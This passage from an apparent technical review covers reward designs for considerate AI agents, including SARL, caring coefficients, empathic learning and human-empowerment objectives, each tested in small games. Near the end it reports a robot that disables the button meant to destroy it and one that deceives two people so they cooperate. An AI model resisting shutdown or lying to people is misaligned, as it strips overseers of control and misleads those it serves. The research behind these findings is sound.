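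The comparison has a design weakness because the scores of the first five agents in the table come from an earlier study, Shapira and Azaria's *Autonomous Agents for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021), while SARL and the agent with equal weights were added later. If the later players were more patient or more experienced, some of SARL's lead over the self-interested planner is due to them. Such a difference can't explain SARL's lead over the agent with equal weights, provided those two were tested together.

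### The cleaning game

In the second experiment, an agent and a human shared a ten-by-ten board with five pieces of dirt. Each player started with 50 points and lost 5 for each move and 1 for staying put. Once all the dirt was gone, both received 100 points, no matter who had cleaned it. Each player therefore benefited from the dirt being cleaned quickly, and benefited more if the other player cleaned it.

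Shapira and Azaria recruited 412 people, who again each played one game, on one of three boards. The self-interested learner used a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and SARL was the same learner with the weighted objective. Both trained against a neural model of human play that correctly predicted between 81 and 86.7 per cent of held-out actions. SARL's weights on the three boards were 0.419, 0.74 and 0.615, higher than on the road because the players' scores were less closely correlated. The table gives averages over the three boards.

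| Agent | Agent's score | Human's score | Times the human stayed put | Selfish | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route through all the dirt | 0.83 | 0.86 | 2.6 | 3.07 | 5.26 |
| Nearest dirt first | 0.69 | 0.78 | 3.1 | 3.52 | 4.81 |
| Farthest dirt it can reach first | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 4.59 | 3.41 |
| Never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 | 9.1 | 6.02 | 2.42 |
| Random | 0.24 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 5.70 | 3.08 |
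| Self-interested learner | 1.10 | 0.11 | 8.8 | 6.13 | 2.95 |
| SARL | 1.19 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 5.37 | 3.76 |

Shapira and Azaria give no unit for these scores, but they are consistent with points divided by 100. An agent that stays put for 39 steps while the human cleans ends with 50 − 39 + 100 = 111 points, which matches the average score of 1.11 for the agent that never moves. Its human partners averaged 0.11, so they lost 139 of a possible 150 points. After subtracting the points lost to their 9.1 stays, the rest of the loss corresponds to 26 moves. That makes about 35 steps in all, close to the agent's 39.

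On this reading, SARL beat the self-interested learner by 9 points (p < 0.01). The learner's results nearly matched those of the agent that never moves, so it had evidently learned to leave the work to the human. This strategy works when the modelled human keeps cleaning. Real people also kept cleaning, but they stayed put nearly nine times per game, and each stay delayed the final reward by one step and took a point off the agent's score.

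The same arithmetic shows roughly how SARL got ahead. Its games lasted about 18 steps instead of 35, although it made only about two more moves than the learner. Of the 17 steps saved, nearly 8 came from people staying put less often. Without those 8 points, SARL's lead would shrink to a point or two, so most of the gain seems to come from the human's willingness to work.

It is less clear whether this was reciprocity. Shapira and Azaria suggest that people stayed put out of revenge, or to make the agent do more of the work. People stayed put twice as often with the agent that followed the shortest route as with SARL, probably because they could see that the shortest-route agent would finish the job without them. If they were simply returning favours, they should have stayed put least with that agent, which they rated by far the most collaborative. SARL did a small share of the work, and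 people still rated it quite selfish. An agent that helps a little gives people less reason for revenge and less opportunity to free-ride.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the formula picks good weights, because Shapira and Azaria tried only one weight on each board besides the purely selfish one. They noticed that people were happiest with SARL on the board where it put the lowest weight on its own score, and least happy where it put the highest. But the boards also differed in layout, and if people were spread evenly, only about 20 played with each agent on each board. Simulation can't replace testing more weights with people if it uses the same human model as the planner. The selfish policy maximises the agent's score in that model by definition, so β = 1 would always score best unless learning failed.

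In both games the designers also wrote the human's reward function, which SARL needs to calculate its objective. Outside a game, someone has to find out what the human wants. Shapira and Azaria suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. But Azaria points out that the agent's model of the human would then depend entirely on observed actions again, which he wants to avoid. Asking people can also be unreliable, because they may not know their own preferences well enough to state them, and they have a reason to exaggerate if the agent acts on their answers.

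### Independent evidence from bargaining

No other group appears to have repeated either experiment. The closest independent tests of the idea come from bargaining, where a failed negotiation hurts both sides, as a crash does. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a task where two players chat to divide books, hats and balls. Each player values the items differently and can earn up to 10 points, but both get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

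Researchers usually train such an agent to maximise its own points against a model that imitates people. About 80 per cent of the recorded conversations ended in a deal, so the imitation model accepted almost anything and the agent learned never to compromise, but real people walked away. The self-interested planner failed in the same way on the road. Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a fair reward, equal to the agent's own points minus three quarters of the difference between the two players' points. When the agent is ahead, this equals SARL's objective with β = 0.25. When it is behind, the human's points count against it, which never happens under SARL's objective. The second remedy kept the selfish reward but replaced the agreeable training partner with a stubborn one.

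Nearly 100 people talked to each of six agents.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Human's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

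The fair agents lost fewer deals but got worse terms in the deals they made (6.28 points against 6.79, p = 0.03). These effects roughly cancelled out, so the agents' own points did not differ significantly overall, but people gained from the fair reward. The third row matters most to a designer who cares only about the agent's score. An agent with an entirely selfish reward did about as well as the fair ones because it trained with a simulated human whose error had been corrected, and so learned that demanding too much ends in no deal.

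*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar bargaining game with 129 people, who were paid for each point. A self-interested agent trained by self-play earned the most, 6.50 points on average. The most cooperative agent earned 6.17 and the fairest 5.98, although people did much better with the fairest agent (7.39 points) than with the self-interested one (5.86). Two agents selected for competitiveness earned only about 5.5. The ranking is uncertain, because the confidence intervals of the top three overlap and the agents differed in their training as well as their aims, but it gives a selfish designer no reason to switch to a cooperative or fair agent.

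The bargaining results are consistent with the 2022 formula. Once a deal is within reach, an extra item for one player is often a loss for the other, so their scores should be less correlated than in driving, and the formula would make the agent more selfish. In driving, crashes dominate both scores, so a selfish agent loses very little by putting the human's score first.

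## Adding the human's outcome for the human's sake

If a selfish agent earned more than SARL, as it may in bargaining, SARL's designers would have reason to take the human's score back out of the reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start instead from the view that designers seldom think of everything that matters, and that an agent gives no weight to anything its reward leaves out. They quote Amodei and colleagues' warning that an objective about one part of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Their extreme example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a robot that goes to fetch coffee and kills everyone in its way. On this view, the human's outcome belongs in the reward even if the agent gains nothing from it.

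*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves that training can't correct this indifference. If an agent's reward and inputs don't depend on what happens to a person, changing which events count as harm to that person doesn't change any step of the training, so the agent ends up behaving the same way.

### Caring coefficients

For players who act at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent this reward:

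r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, and i runs over the other players. The agent may not know what player i wants, so it weights each possible reward function rᵢⱼ by its probability P(rᵢⱼ). α₁ and αᵢ are the caring coefficients. The agent ignores player i's reward when αᵢ = 0 and its own when α₁ = 0. A negative αᵢ would make the agent try to hurt player i, which the designers mention as a possible misuse.

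Only the ratio between the coefficients affects the best policy. With one human and α₁ = 1, SARL's outcome weight β corresponds to α₂ = (1 − β)/β. Equal weights give α₂ = 1. The β of 0.13 that SARL used on the road gives α₂ = 6.7, so the agent weighted the human's score almost seven times as heavily as its own, even though it was built for selfish reasons.

The other players follow fixed policies, so the problem remains an MDP. The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) defends this as a deliberate choice, because an agent can't compel people to cooperate. People may still adapt to the agent. The conference version focuses on a reward the agent gets when its own episode ends. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the coefficients to what others are able to do instead of what they score.

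### Two agents and one key

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the simultaneous reward in Craft-World, a grid modelled on the video game *Minecraft*. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, make a box in a factory and leave. The factory is locked, there is only one key, and agents can put it down in only two places. Agents lose one point per step. The second agent follows a script. If it has everything but the key, it goes to one of the two places and waits for the first agent to return the key. If the key never comes back, the second agent loses 100 points.

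Depending on α₂, the first agent learned one of three policies.

| First agent's policy | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With α₁ = 1, these policies are worth −24 − 123α₂, −25 − 33α₂ and −33 − 25α₂ to the first agent. Returning the key is better than leaving with it when

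−25 − 33α₂ > −24 − 123α₂, so 90α₂ > 1 and α₂ > 1/90.

Letting the second agent go first is better than returning the key afterwards when

−33 − 25α₂ > −25 − 33α₂, so 8α₂ > 8 and α₂ > 1.

At the first switching point, the agent gives up one point and saves the other player 90. At the second, it gives up eight points and the other player gains eight, so the total doesn't change. An agent with α₂ = 1 has no preference about who goes first, like the driver with equal weights in the road example.

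The designer doesn't need to choose α₂ precisely, because any value between 1/90 and 1 leads to the same policy. A designer who picks 0.1, for example, can be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction without changing what the agent does.

But this wide range comes from the 100-point penalty. If the second agent lost only 10 points for never getting the key, it would score −33 whether or not the first agent returned the key, so returning it would never be worth the extra step. The reward makes the first agent considerate only if the designer has already specified how bad failure is for the other player. The experiment also involved no people, and the second agent was a script that waits for the key.

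### Estimating the human's reward by swapping places

Outside a game, the agent rarely has a list of the human's possible reward functions. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) uses the agent's own experience to estimate how well the other player is likely to do. The method builds on deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that learn to estimate Q-values. An action's Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards.

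The agent trains one network on its own rewards in the usual way. After each move, it also constructs an imaginary state s̃′, in which it and the other player have changed places, and uses the first network to estimate how well it would do there. It takes this estimate as the other player's value. A second network, which chooses the agent's actions, learns to predict

β · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s̃′, a′)

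where Q comes from the first network, each maximum is over the next action a′, and β is the weight on the agent's own value. Both terms use the selfish network, so the agent judges each next state as if it would act selfishly from then on. It considers the other player one move at a time and doesn't plan to be considerate later.

Bussmann and colleagues tried this on two small grids. In one, a robot earns a point for each step it keeps running and shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The selfish robot harmed the cat often, which also removed the only danger in the room. Robots with a lower β learned more slowly and survived for less time, but harmed the cat less. In the other grid, a robot collects batteries alongside a human, simulated by a program that moves at random. Each further battery is worth less to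 its owner than the last. The division was most equal at β = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

Swapping places works in these grids because both players want the same things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that it can fail when the players want different things. For example, an empathic robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket would judge a cat next to the socket to be well off, even though the cat doesn't want to be plugged in. They suggest sharing only negative rewards, such as those for physical damage, since most bodies are vulnerable in similar ways.

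The method can fail on the single-track road, even though both drivers have the same rewards, because they are going in opposite directions. If they swap squares in the nose-to-nose state, the agent is past the human and two clear moves from home, so the network values its position at almost 29 points, but the real human is blocked and may be about to lose 100. A designer would have to turn the board round as well as swap the drivers.

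Two later methods relax the assumption of shared values. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) trains an extra network to alter the other player's state so that the agent, in the altered state, would choose the action that the other player chose. If the agent collects green pellets and the other player collects red ones, the network learns to swap the colours. The method still requires the two players' goals to match up in some way.

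Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. One of their tests is Clean Up, a game in which five artificial agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river for no reward. When two of the five valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, the estimates were wrong, but the agents produced about as much as agents that saw everyone's true rewards, and their poorest member did better. Neither kind of agent gave more apples to those who valued them more, so the wrong estimates may have done little harm because the agents had no use for the correct values. The agents also all wanted apples, so their disagreement was much milder than the one between the robot and the cat.

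### Paying only for what the agent adds

Even when the agent knows the human's reward, adding it directly to the agent's own reward can reinforce behaviour that didn't help the human. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem of credit assignment, or working out which actions caused a reward. If a human does well while the agent stands nearby, the agent may learn to stand nearby because it also receives the human's reward.

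Their remedy is to compare the human's return with a baseline:

Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V_H(s)

G_H is the human's discounted future reward when the agent takes action a in state s and the two then play on. V_H(s) is the reward the human could expect from the same state with the original agent, before any training to help. The human gain, Δ, is G_H minus V_H(s). The baseline is therefore the human's result with a self-centred partner rather than alone. On the road, a driver alone gets the maximum score, so no agent could produce a gain over that baseline. People did much worse with the self-interested planner, so an agent can improve on that result just by crashing less.

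The agent then trains on the signal

A(s, a) + α · [Δ(s, a) − Δ̂(s)]

where A is how much better the action turned out for the agent's own task than expected, and Δ̂ is the average of the positive gains in that state. Gao and colleagues also describe a filter that discards actions with no positive gain.

It isn't clear why this should work. Both V_H and Δ̂ depend on the state and not on the action, and Mohamed and colleagues note that subtracting such a term leaves the average policy update unchanged. Without the filter, the agent should on average learn the same thing as if it received the human's reward directly. With the filter, training would discourage small favours and ignore harm. If the average positive gain is 3, an action with a gain of 1 counts as −2, while an action that harms the human counts as zero. However, the published pseudocode applies the filter only when estimating Δ̂,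 so any advantage may come from less noisy training.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an older method for large groups that assigns credit more directly. Each agent's reward is what the group achieved minus what it would have achieved without that agent's contribution. This removes the noise from everyone else's actions, but it requires a way to calculate what would have happened without the agent.

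Gao and colleagues tested their agent in *Honor of Kings*, a five-against-five game, with four agents joining one human. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game besides winning, and built the human's reward from the four most popular answers. Each type of agent played 10,000 simulated games with an imitation model as the human. Agents that directly received the human's reward followed the human around for the whole game and won far less often. The gain-based agents helped more with most of the four goals and won only slightly less often than the original agents.

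The same 30 people then played 20 games each, some with the original agents and some with the gain-based ones. The table gives their average results.

| | Top 1% of players: original agents | Top 1%: gain-based agents | Top 30% of players: original agents | Top 30%: gain-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Most-valuable-player score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
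| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources collected | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Overall rating of the agents (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

People clearly preferred playing with the gain-based agents, even though they won less often and each win earned them an extra $2. The size of the drop in wins is uncertain, because the percentages fit 150 games per agent in each group, which gives the differences of 5 and 4 points a standard error of more than 5 points each. Agents that received the human's reward directly won so rarely that Gao and colleagues didn't test them with people. The human results therefore show that people like agents that help them with their own goals, but not that the gain formula is the best way to train such agents.

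### Comparing one player's points with another's

Like SARL's objective, all these rewards require the players' points to be on comparable scales. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues admit that players' rewards may be on very different scales and suitable coefficients may be hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory that counts in utils and another that counts in micro-utils. Adding the two gives the second far too much weight.

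In Craft-World, suppose the designer recorded the second agent's rewards in tenths of a point. Its scores would become −1,230, −330 and −250, and the switching points would fall to 1/900 and 1/10. An agent with α₂ = 0.5 would now let the second agent go first instead of going first itself, even though only the unit had changed.

Theory supports adding up the rewards but doesn't determine the weights. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. But all three outcomes in Craft-World are Pareto-optimal, including the one where the second agent loses 123 points.

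In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) say people's utilities can be compared on a common scale if some change to the world can serve as a unit for everyone, so that t units of it raise each person's utility by t. On the road, one step less delay could be this unit, since each driver loses one point per step of delay. But the designer chose that penalty, and a real driver on the way to hospital would lose more per minute than one on a Sunday outing. Caradonna and Raines also show that several well-known ways of combining utilities, such as adding or multiplying them, differ only in the unit they use. Where more than one unit fits, the designer needs an economic or ethical reason to choose between them.

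The usual practical solution is to normalise the rewards. *MORAL* (2022) divides each reward function by the size of the return that its own expert policy achieves. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten then has no effect, because the divisor also grows tenfold. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) adds that normalising stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating.

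However, normalising can produce strange weights. If a driver gets only 5 points for arriving instead of 30, her best possible score is 1 instead of 26, so after the division, each point she loses counts 26 times as much as another driver's. *MORAL* uses the division to keep learning stable, not to decide whose losses matter most. *EMOTE* avoids the division by estimating the other player's rewards with the agent's own value function, so they come out on a similar scale. This assumes that the human's red pellet is worth about as much as the agent's green one.

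Another reply is to protect whoever is worst off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define a reward that depends on the lowest expected return among the players, and another that uses the worst case among the goals a person might have. Such rewards can prevent the unequal results that a plain sum allows. In Clean Up, agents that benefited from each other's true rewards harvested 1,530 apples in total, but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents that disliked being ahead or behind, and judged this by their own reward models, harvested about 12 per cent less but shared both apples and cleaning almost equally. Protecting the worst-off still requires comparing the players, since the agent has to know who is worst off. The worst-case version also counts every possible goal in full, however improbable, so a very unlikely goal can determine the reward.

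A designer can also count only losses. Let V(s) be how well another person can expect to do from state s onwards. The agent then gets credit for

Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s′ is the state in which the agent finishes, s₀ is the initial state, and the sum runs over the possible functions V. Making someone worse off than at the start lowers the reward, but making them better off doesn't raise it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the three rules with an agent that plays with a doll and leaves it for others to use. If the average counts, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. If the worst case counts, it chooses the place that minimises the distance for whoever is farthest away. If only losses count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would hurt one of them. This rule suits the road well, since the agent there can cost the human points but can't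 help beyond staying out of the way. The size of a loss still depends on the scale, and the agent will cause one if it gains enough in return.

Balogh tries to rule out that trade. He shows that a fixed penalty for harm can be enough if the agent's own rewards are bounded, but not if they can grow without limit. In his model, each action gets a separate score between 0 and 1 based on its worst consequences for the people affected. The agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. Its own reward is no longer weighed against the harm, so the scale of that reward doesn't matter. In a small simulated world where people ask for water, agents with this rule caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the designer still has to compare harms with each other. Balogh scores a missed request for water at 0.2 and a poisoning at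 0.

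## Rewarding what the human is able to do

Weighing harms against each other requires at least a rough idea of what people want, which the agent often hasn't been told. It can try to infer a person's goal from their actions, but if it guesses wrong, its help may get in the way. Some researchers therefore reward the agent for the range of goals the person could reach, without trying to work out which one the person has.

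Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of someone in a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to their destination if it knew where that was, but it can clear the way without knowing.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure of how much control someone has over their surroundings, and called it empowerment. It treats the environment as a communication channel. The input is the sequence A of the person's next T actions, and the output is the state S after T steps. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or the most information that the actions can carry about the later state:

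E(s) = max over p of [ H(S | s) − H(S | A, s) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if many end states are likely. The second is large if the end state remains uncertain even when the actions are known, and subtracting it keeps luck from counting as control. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p for the action sequences. p is used only to calculate the capacity, and nobody has to act according to it. If the world is deterministic, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the person can bring about.

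On the single-track road, suppose the agent has parked on the road in column 4, facing the human in column 3. After three steps the human can be on the road, on the verge or in a crash. With these three possible end states, the human's empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the agent parks on the verge instead, the human can reach seven end states: three road squares, two verge squares, the far end and a crash. Empowerment then rises to log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. An agent that maximises the human's empowerment therefore pulls over, even though it hasn't been told where the human is going. However, this measure gives a crash the same weight as a safe arrival.

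Du and colleagues add the human's empowerment to whatever other reward the agent has:

R = R_original + c · E_human

The coefficient c sets how many points a bit is worth. Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated human, who heads straight for a goal whenever the path is clear. The agent can move the blocks but can't see the goal. They compared this agent with others that infer the goal from a list of candidates, running 100 trials for each of two starting positions. The table gives the share of trials in which the human reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

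| Agent | Human starts in a corner | Human starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises a cheaper substitute for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
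| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference works better than maximising the human's empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When goal inference fails, the agent has usually put a block on top of the real goal. The human then waits next to the block, which gives the agent no new information, so both stay stuck. An agent that maximises the human's empowerment would move the block, since that gives the human another square to go to. Its help is slower because it also opens up squares the human doesn't want.

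The faster substitute for empowerment in the table is the variance of the states that random actions lead to. Du and colleagues needed it because calculating empowerment takes too long for an agent that learns while a person plays. They used it to train an agent to assist people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The agent learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed successfully more often. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) recommended the paper but listed the simple test domains and the substitute's assumptions about noise among its limitations.

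### From reachable states to reachable goals

Channel capacity doesn't measure whether people can use their options. Someone facing a thousand unlabelled buttons has high empowerment if each button does something different. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure that counts goals and allows for human error.

A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The agent needs a human model for each goal, π_H(b | s, g), but it doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has. The person's capability for goal g is

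- C_g(s) = 1 if s is in g,
- C_g(s) = 0 if s is a terminal state outside g,
- C_g(s) = γ_h · E[C_g(s′)] in every other state.

The expectation E averages over the next state s′, given how the agent, the person and everyone else behave. C_g is thus the probability that the person will reach the goal, discounted by γ_h for each step it takes.

The second line means that whatever a person hasn't achieved by the end of the game counts as out of reach. This makes sense after a crash. But if a designer ends the road model as soon as the agent arrives, the human's capability for getting across would be zero, even though the road ahead has just cleared. A designer who uses this measure therefore has to let the game run until the human has finished too.

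The person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Suppose someone in a closed room can be sure of reaching any of four goals. Ignoring the discount, each capability is 1, so their power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent opens a door to four more goals, it rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. If the person had only an even chance of reaching each goal behind the door, the sum would be 4 + 4 × 0.25 = 5, and the open door would be worth only a third of a bit.

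Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions they think any measure of power should meet. For example, moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, and a person's total power across two unrelated games should be the sum of their power in each.

They prove that, for a one-step choice with fully rational people and ζ = 1, I is never lower than empowerment. With fallible people, the two measures lead to different behaviour. Suppose a person is exponentially more likely to choose actions with better prospects, and let β_h be their degree of rationality. An agent that maximises I should then offer about (e^(β_h) − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 for β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, while an agent that maximises empowerment would keep adding options. If the person makes a mistake one time in ten and γ_h is 0.99, the agent that maximises I should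 also ask for confirmation once before it carries out an order.

Capabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so no one's power can dominate just because their rewards are in larger units. But the way the designer lists the goals can still inflate it. If the designer divides each of the four goals behind the door into ten finer ones, opening the door raises the person's power to log₂ 44 ≈ 5.5 bits instead of 3, though the room hasn't changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the result or invite manipulation. They suggest making every state a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

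### Adding up power over people and time

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h(s))

where h runs over the people and ξ is greater than 0. Each further bit makes a person's term in the sum smaller, so extra power counts for less the more the person already has. Long-term power combines the values of P along the future course of the game:

L(s) = −log₂ E[ (Σ_t γ_r^t · 2^(−η · P(s_t)))^ρ ]

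Here γ_r is the agent's own discount factor, a larger η penalises periods of low power more heavily, and a larger ρ penalises uncertainty. The agent chooses actions that lead to a higher L more often, but not always, which should limit the damage if the measure omits something important.

With ρ = 1, maximising L amounts to collecting a reward of −2^(−η·P(s)) at every step, much as in an ordinary MDP. But here the reward changes with the agent's policy, because people's capabilities depend on what the agent will do later.

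Since this reward is always negative, the agent can gain by ending the game. Suppose η = ξ = 1 and a single person can achieve any of four goals, which gives the agent a reward of −1/4 per step. If the agent ends the game in a state that meets just one of the goals, the person has 0 bits and the agent receives −1, but only once. For any γ_r above 0.75, the agent therefore does better by ending the game at once than by keeping all four goals achievable. The designer can prevent this by modelling the end as a state that leads back to itself, so that the negative reward continues. Heitzig and Potham do this in an example where a person can destroy the robot.

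In that example, the robot usually disables the button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help, but leaves the pause button working. In another example, two people each do better by cooperating if they expect the other not to. The robot gains by making each believe that the other won't cooperate, because both then cooperate. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, given that it increases people's power, though many people would object to the lie.

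### The key and the door

The only experiment with this kind of measure is in an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which uses slightly different equations. In a small grid, a locked door separates a simulated human from the square they want to reach, and only the robot can fetch the key. Every open square is a possible goal, and the robot doesn't know which is the real one.

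The program first learned how the human would behave for each possible goal, then used this human model to train the robot, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and both discount factors at 0.99. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It received no reward for the steps themselves, but they led to reward because each brought the human closer to squares that had been out of reach.

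The test shows that the objective can produce a useful chain of actions when the right answer is obvious. The strongest evidence is that the robot stepped aside, since a robot that had learned only to open doors might have stayed in the doorway. But there were only five runs, all on one map, and a method that failed a third of the time would still have a 13 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. The human also behaved just as the human model predicted, so the test left out the errors that made the planners on the road and in the kitchen do badly with real people. And with only one human in the grid, it couldn't test how the robot divides power between people.

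### When help for one person harms another

An agent that increases one person's options may reduce somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens when an assistant, a user and a bystander share a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then moved to another square. The assistant learned to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal.

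Yang and colleagues define an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the course of the game than with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
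|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

One assistant harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and, unable to pull them back, standing on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user. Those that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, probably because they calculated empowerment as if the bystander would move at random anyway.

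The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the definition counts any loss, however small. If they were calculated using exactly that definition, an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score 50 per cent, and most of the figures in the table are near or below that. The layouts also start with the user boxed in and most other boxes away from the bystander's path, so the bystander has more to lose. The clearest result, the 96 per cent, counts against goal inference. In the last two rows, where the difference between the columns is significant, maximising the user's empowerment did less harm. The harm seems to come from serving only one person, whether the agent infers that person's goal or maximises their empowerment.

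Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which players needed a key to score. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's score fell significantly.

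A plain sum still lets a large gain for the user outweigh a loss for the bystander. The formula for P limits such trades. Suppose the user and the bystander can each reach four goals. With ξ = 1, their terms add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the agent takes away two of the bystander's goals, the bystander's term alone becomes 1/2, so no gain to the user can make up for the loss. Under a plain sum, the agent would accept this one-bit loss if the user gained more than one bit.

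Nobody has yet tested whether an agent with this objective treats bystanders better. It would probably leave the user at least as badly off as the plain sum did, and the agent would need a human model for every bystander, including people it has never met. The protection also weakens as the number of people who benefit grows. With ξ = 1, the agent may take one person's last bit if this raises two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each. To rule out such trades when k other people benefit, Heitzig and Potham require 2^ξ to be at least k + 1, so protecting one person's last bit against the interests of a million others takes a ξ of about 20.

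## Treating the human as a second player

Nearly all the agents described so far plan with a human model that stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts. But people may stop pulling over once they learn that an agent always gives way, and refitting the model to their new behaviour may only confirm the agent's policy. Suppose the drivers in a town yield to a delivery robot in 80 per cent of meetings. If pulling over is worth 10 points to the robot, it should advance only when the chance of a driver yielding is above 86 per cent, as calculated earlier, so it always pulls over. The drivers notice and stop yielding. A model fitted to the new data predicts that people never yield, so the robot keeps pulling over.

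Now suppose the town had started with a robot that never gives way. Drivers would have learned to pull over, and a model fitted to their behaviour would predict that people always yield. Each model is accurate for the robot that people met and wrong for the other one. Unlike errors caused by too little data, this problem would not be fixed by more data of the same kind. People can even respond to the agent within a single game. In the cleaning game, they often stopped working when the agent left the work to them.

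### Equilibria of the road game

A Markov game keeps the human's actions and reward in the model, and each player's expected return depends on both players' policies. If the model instead treats one fixed human policy as part of the environment, solving it gives the agent's best response, the policy with the highest expected return against that human policy. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other.

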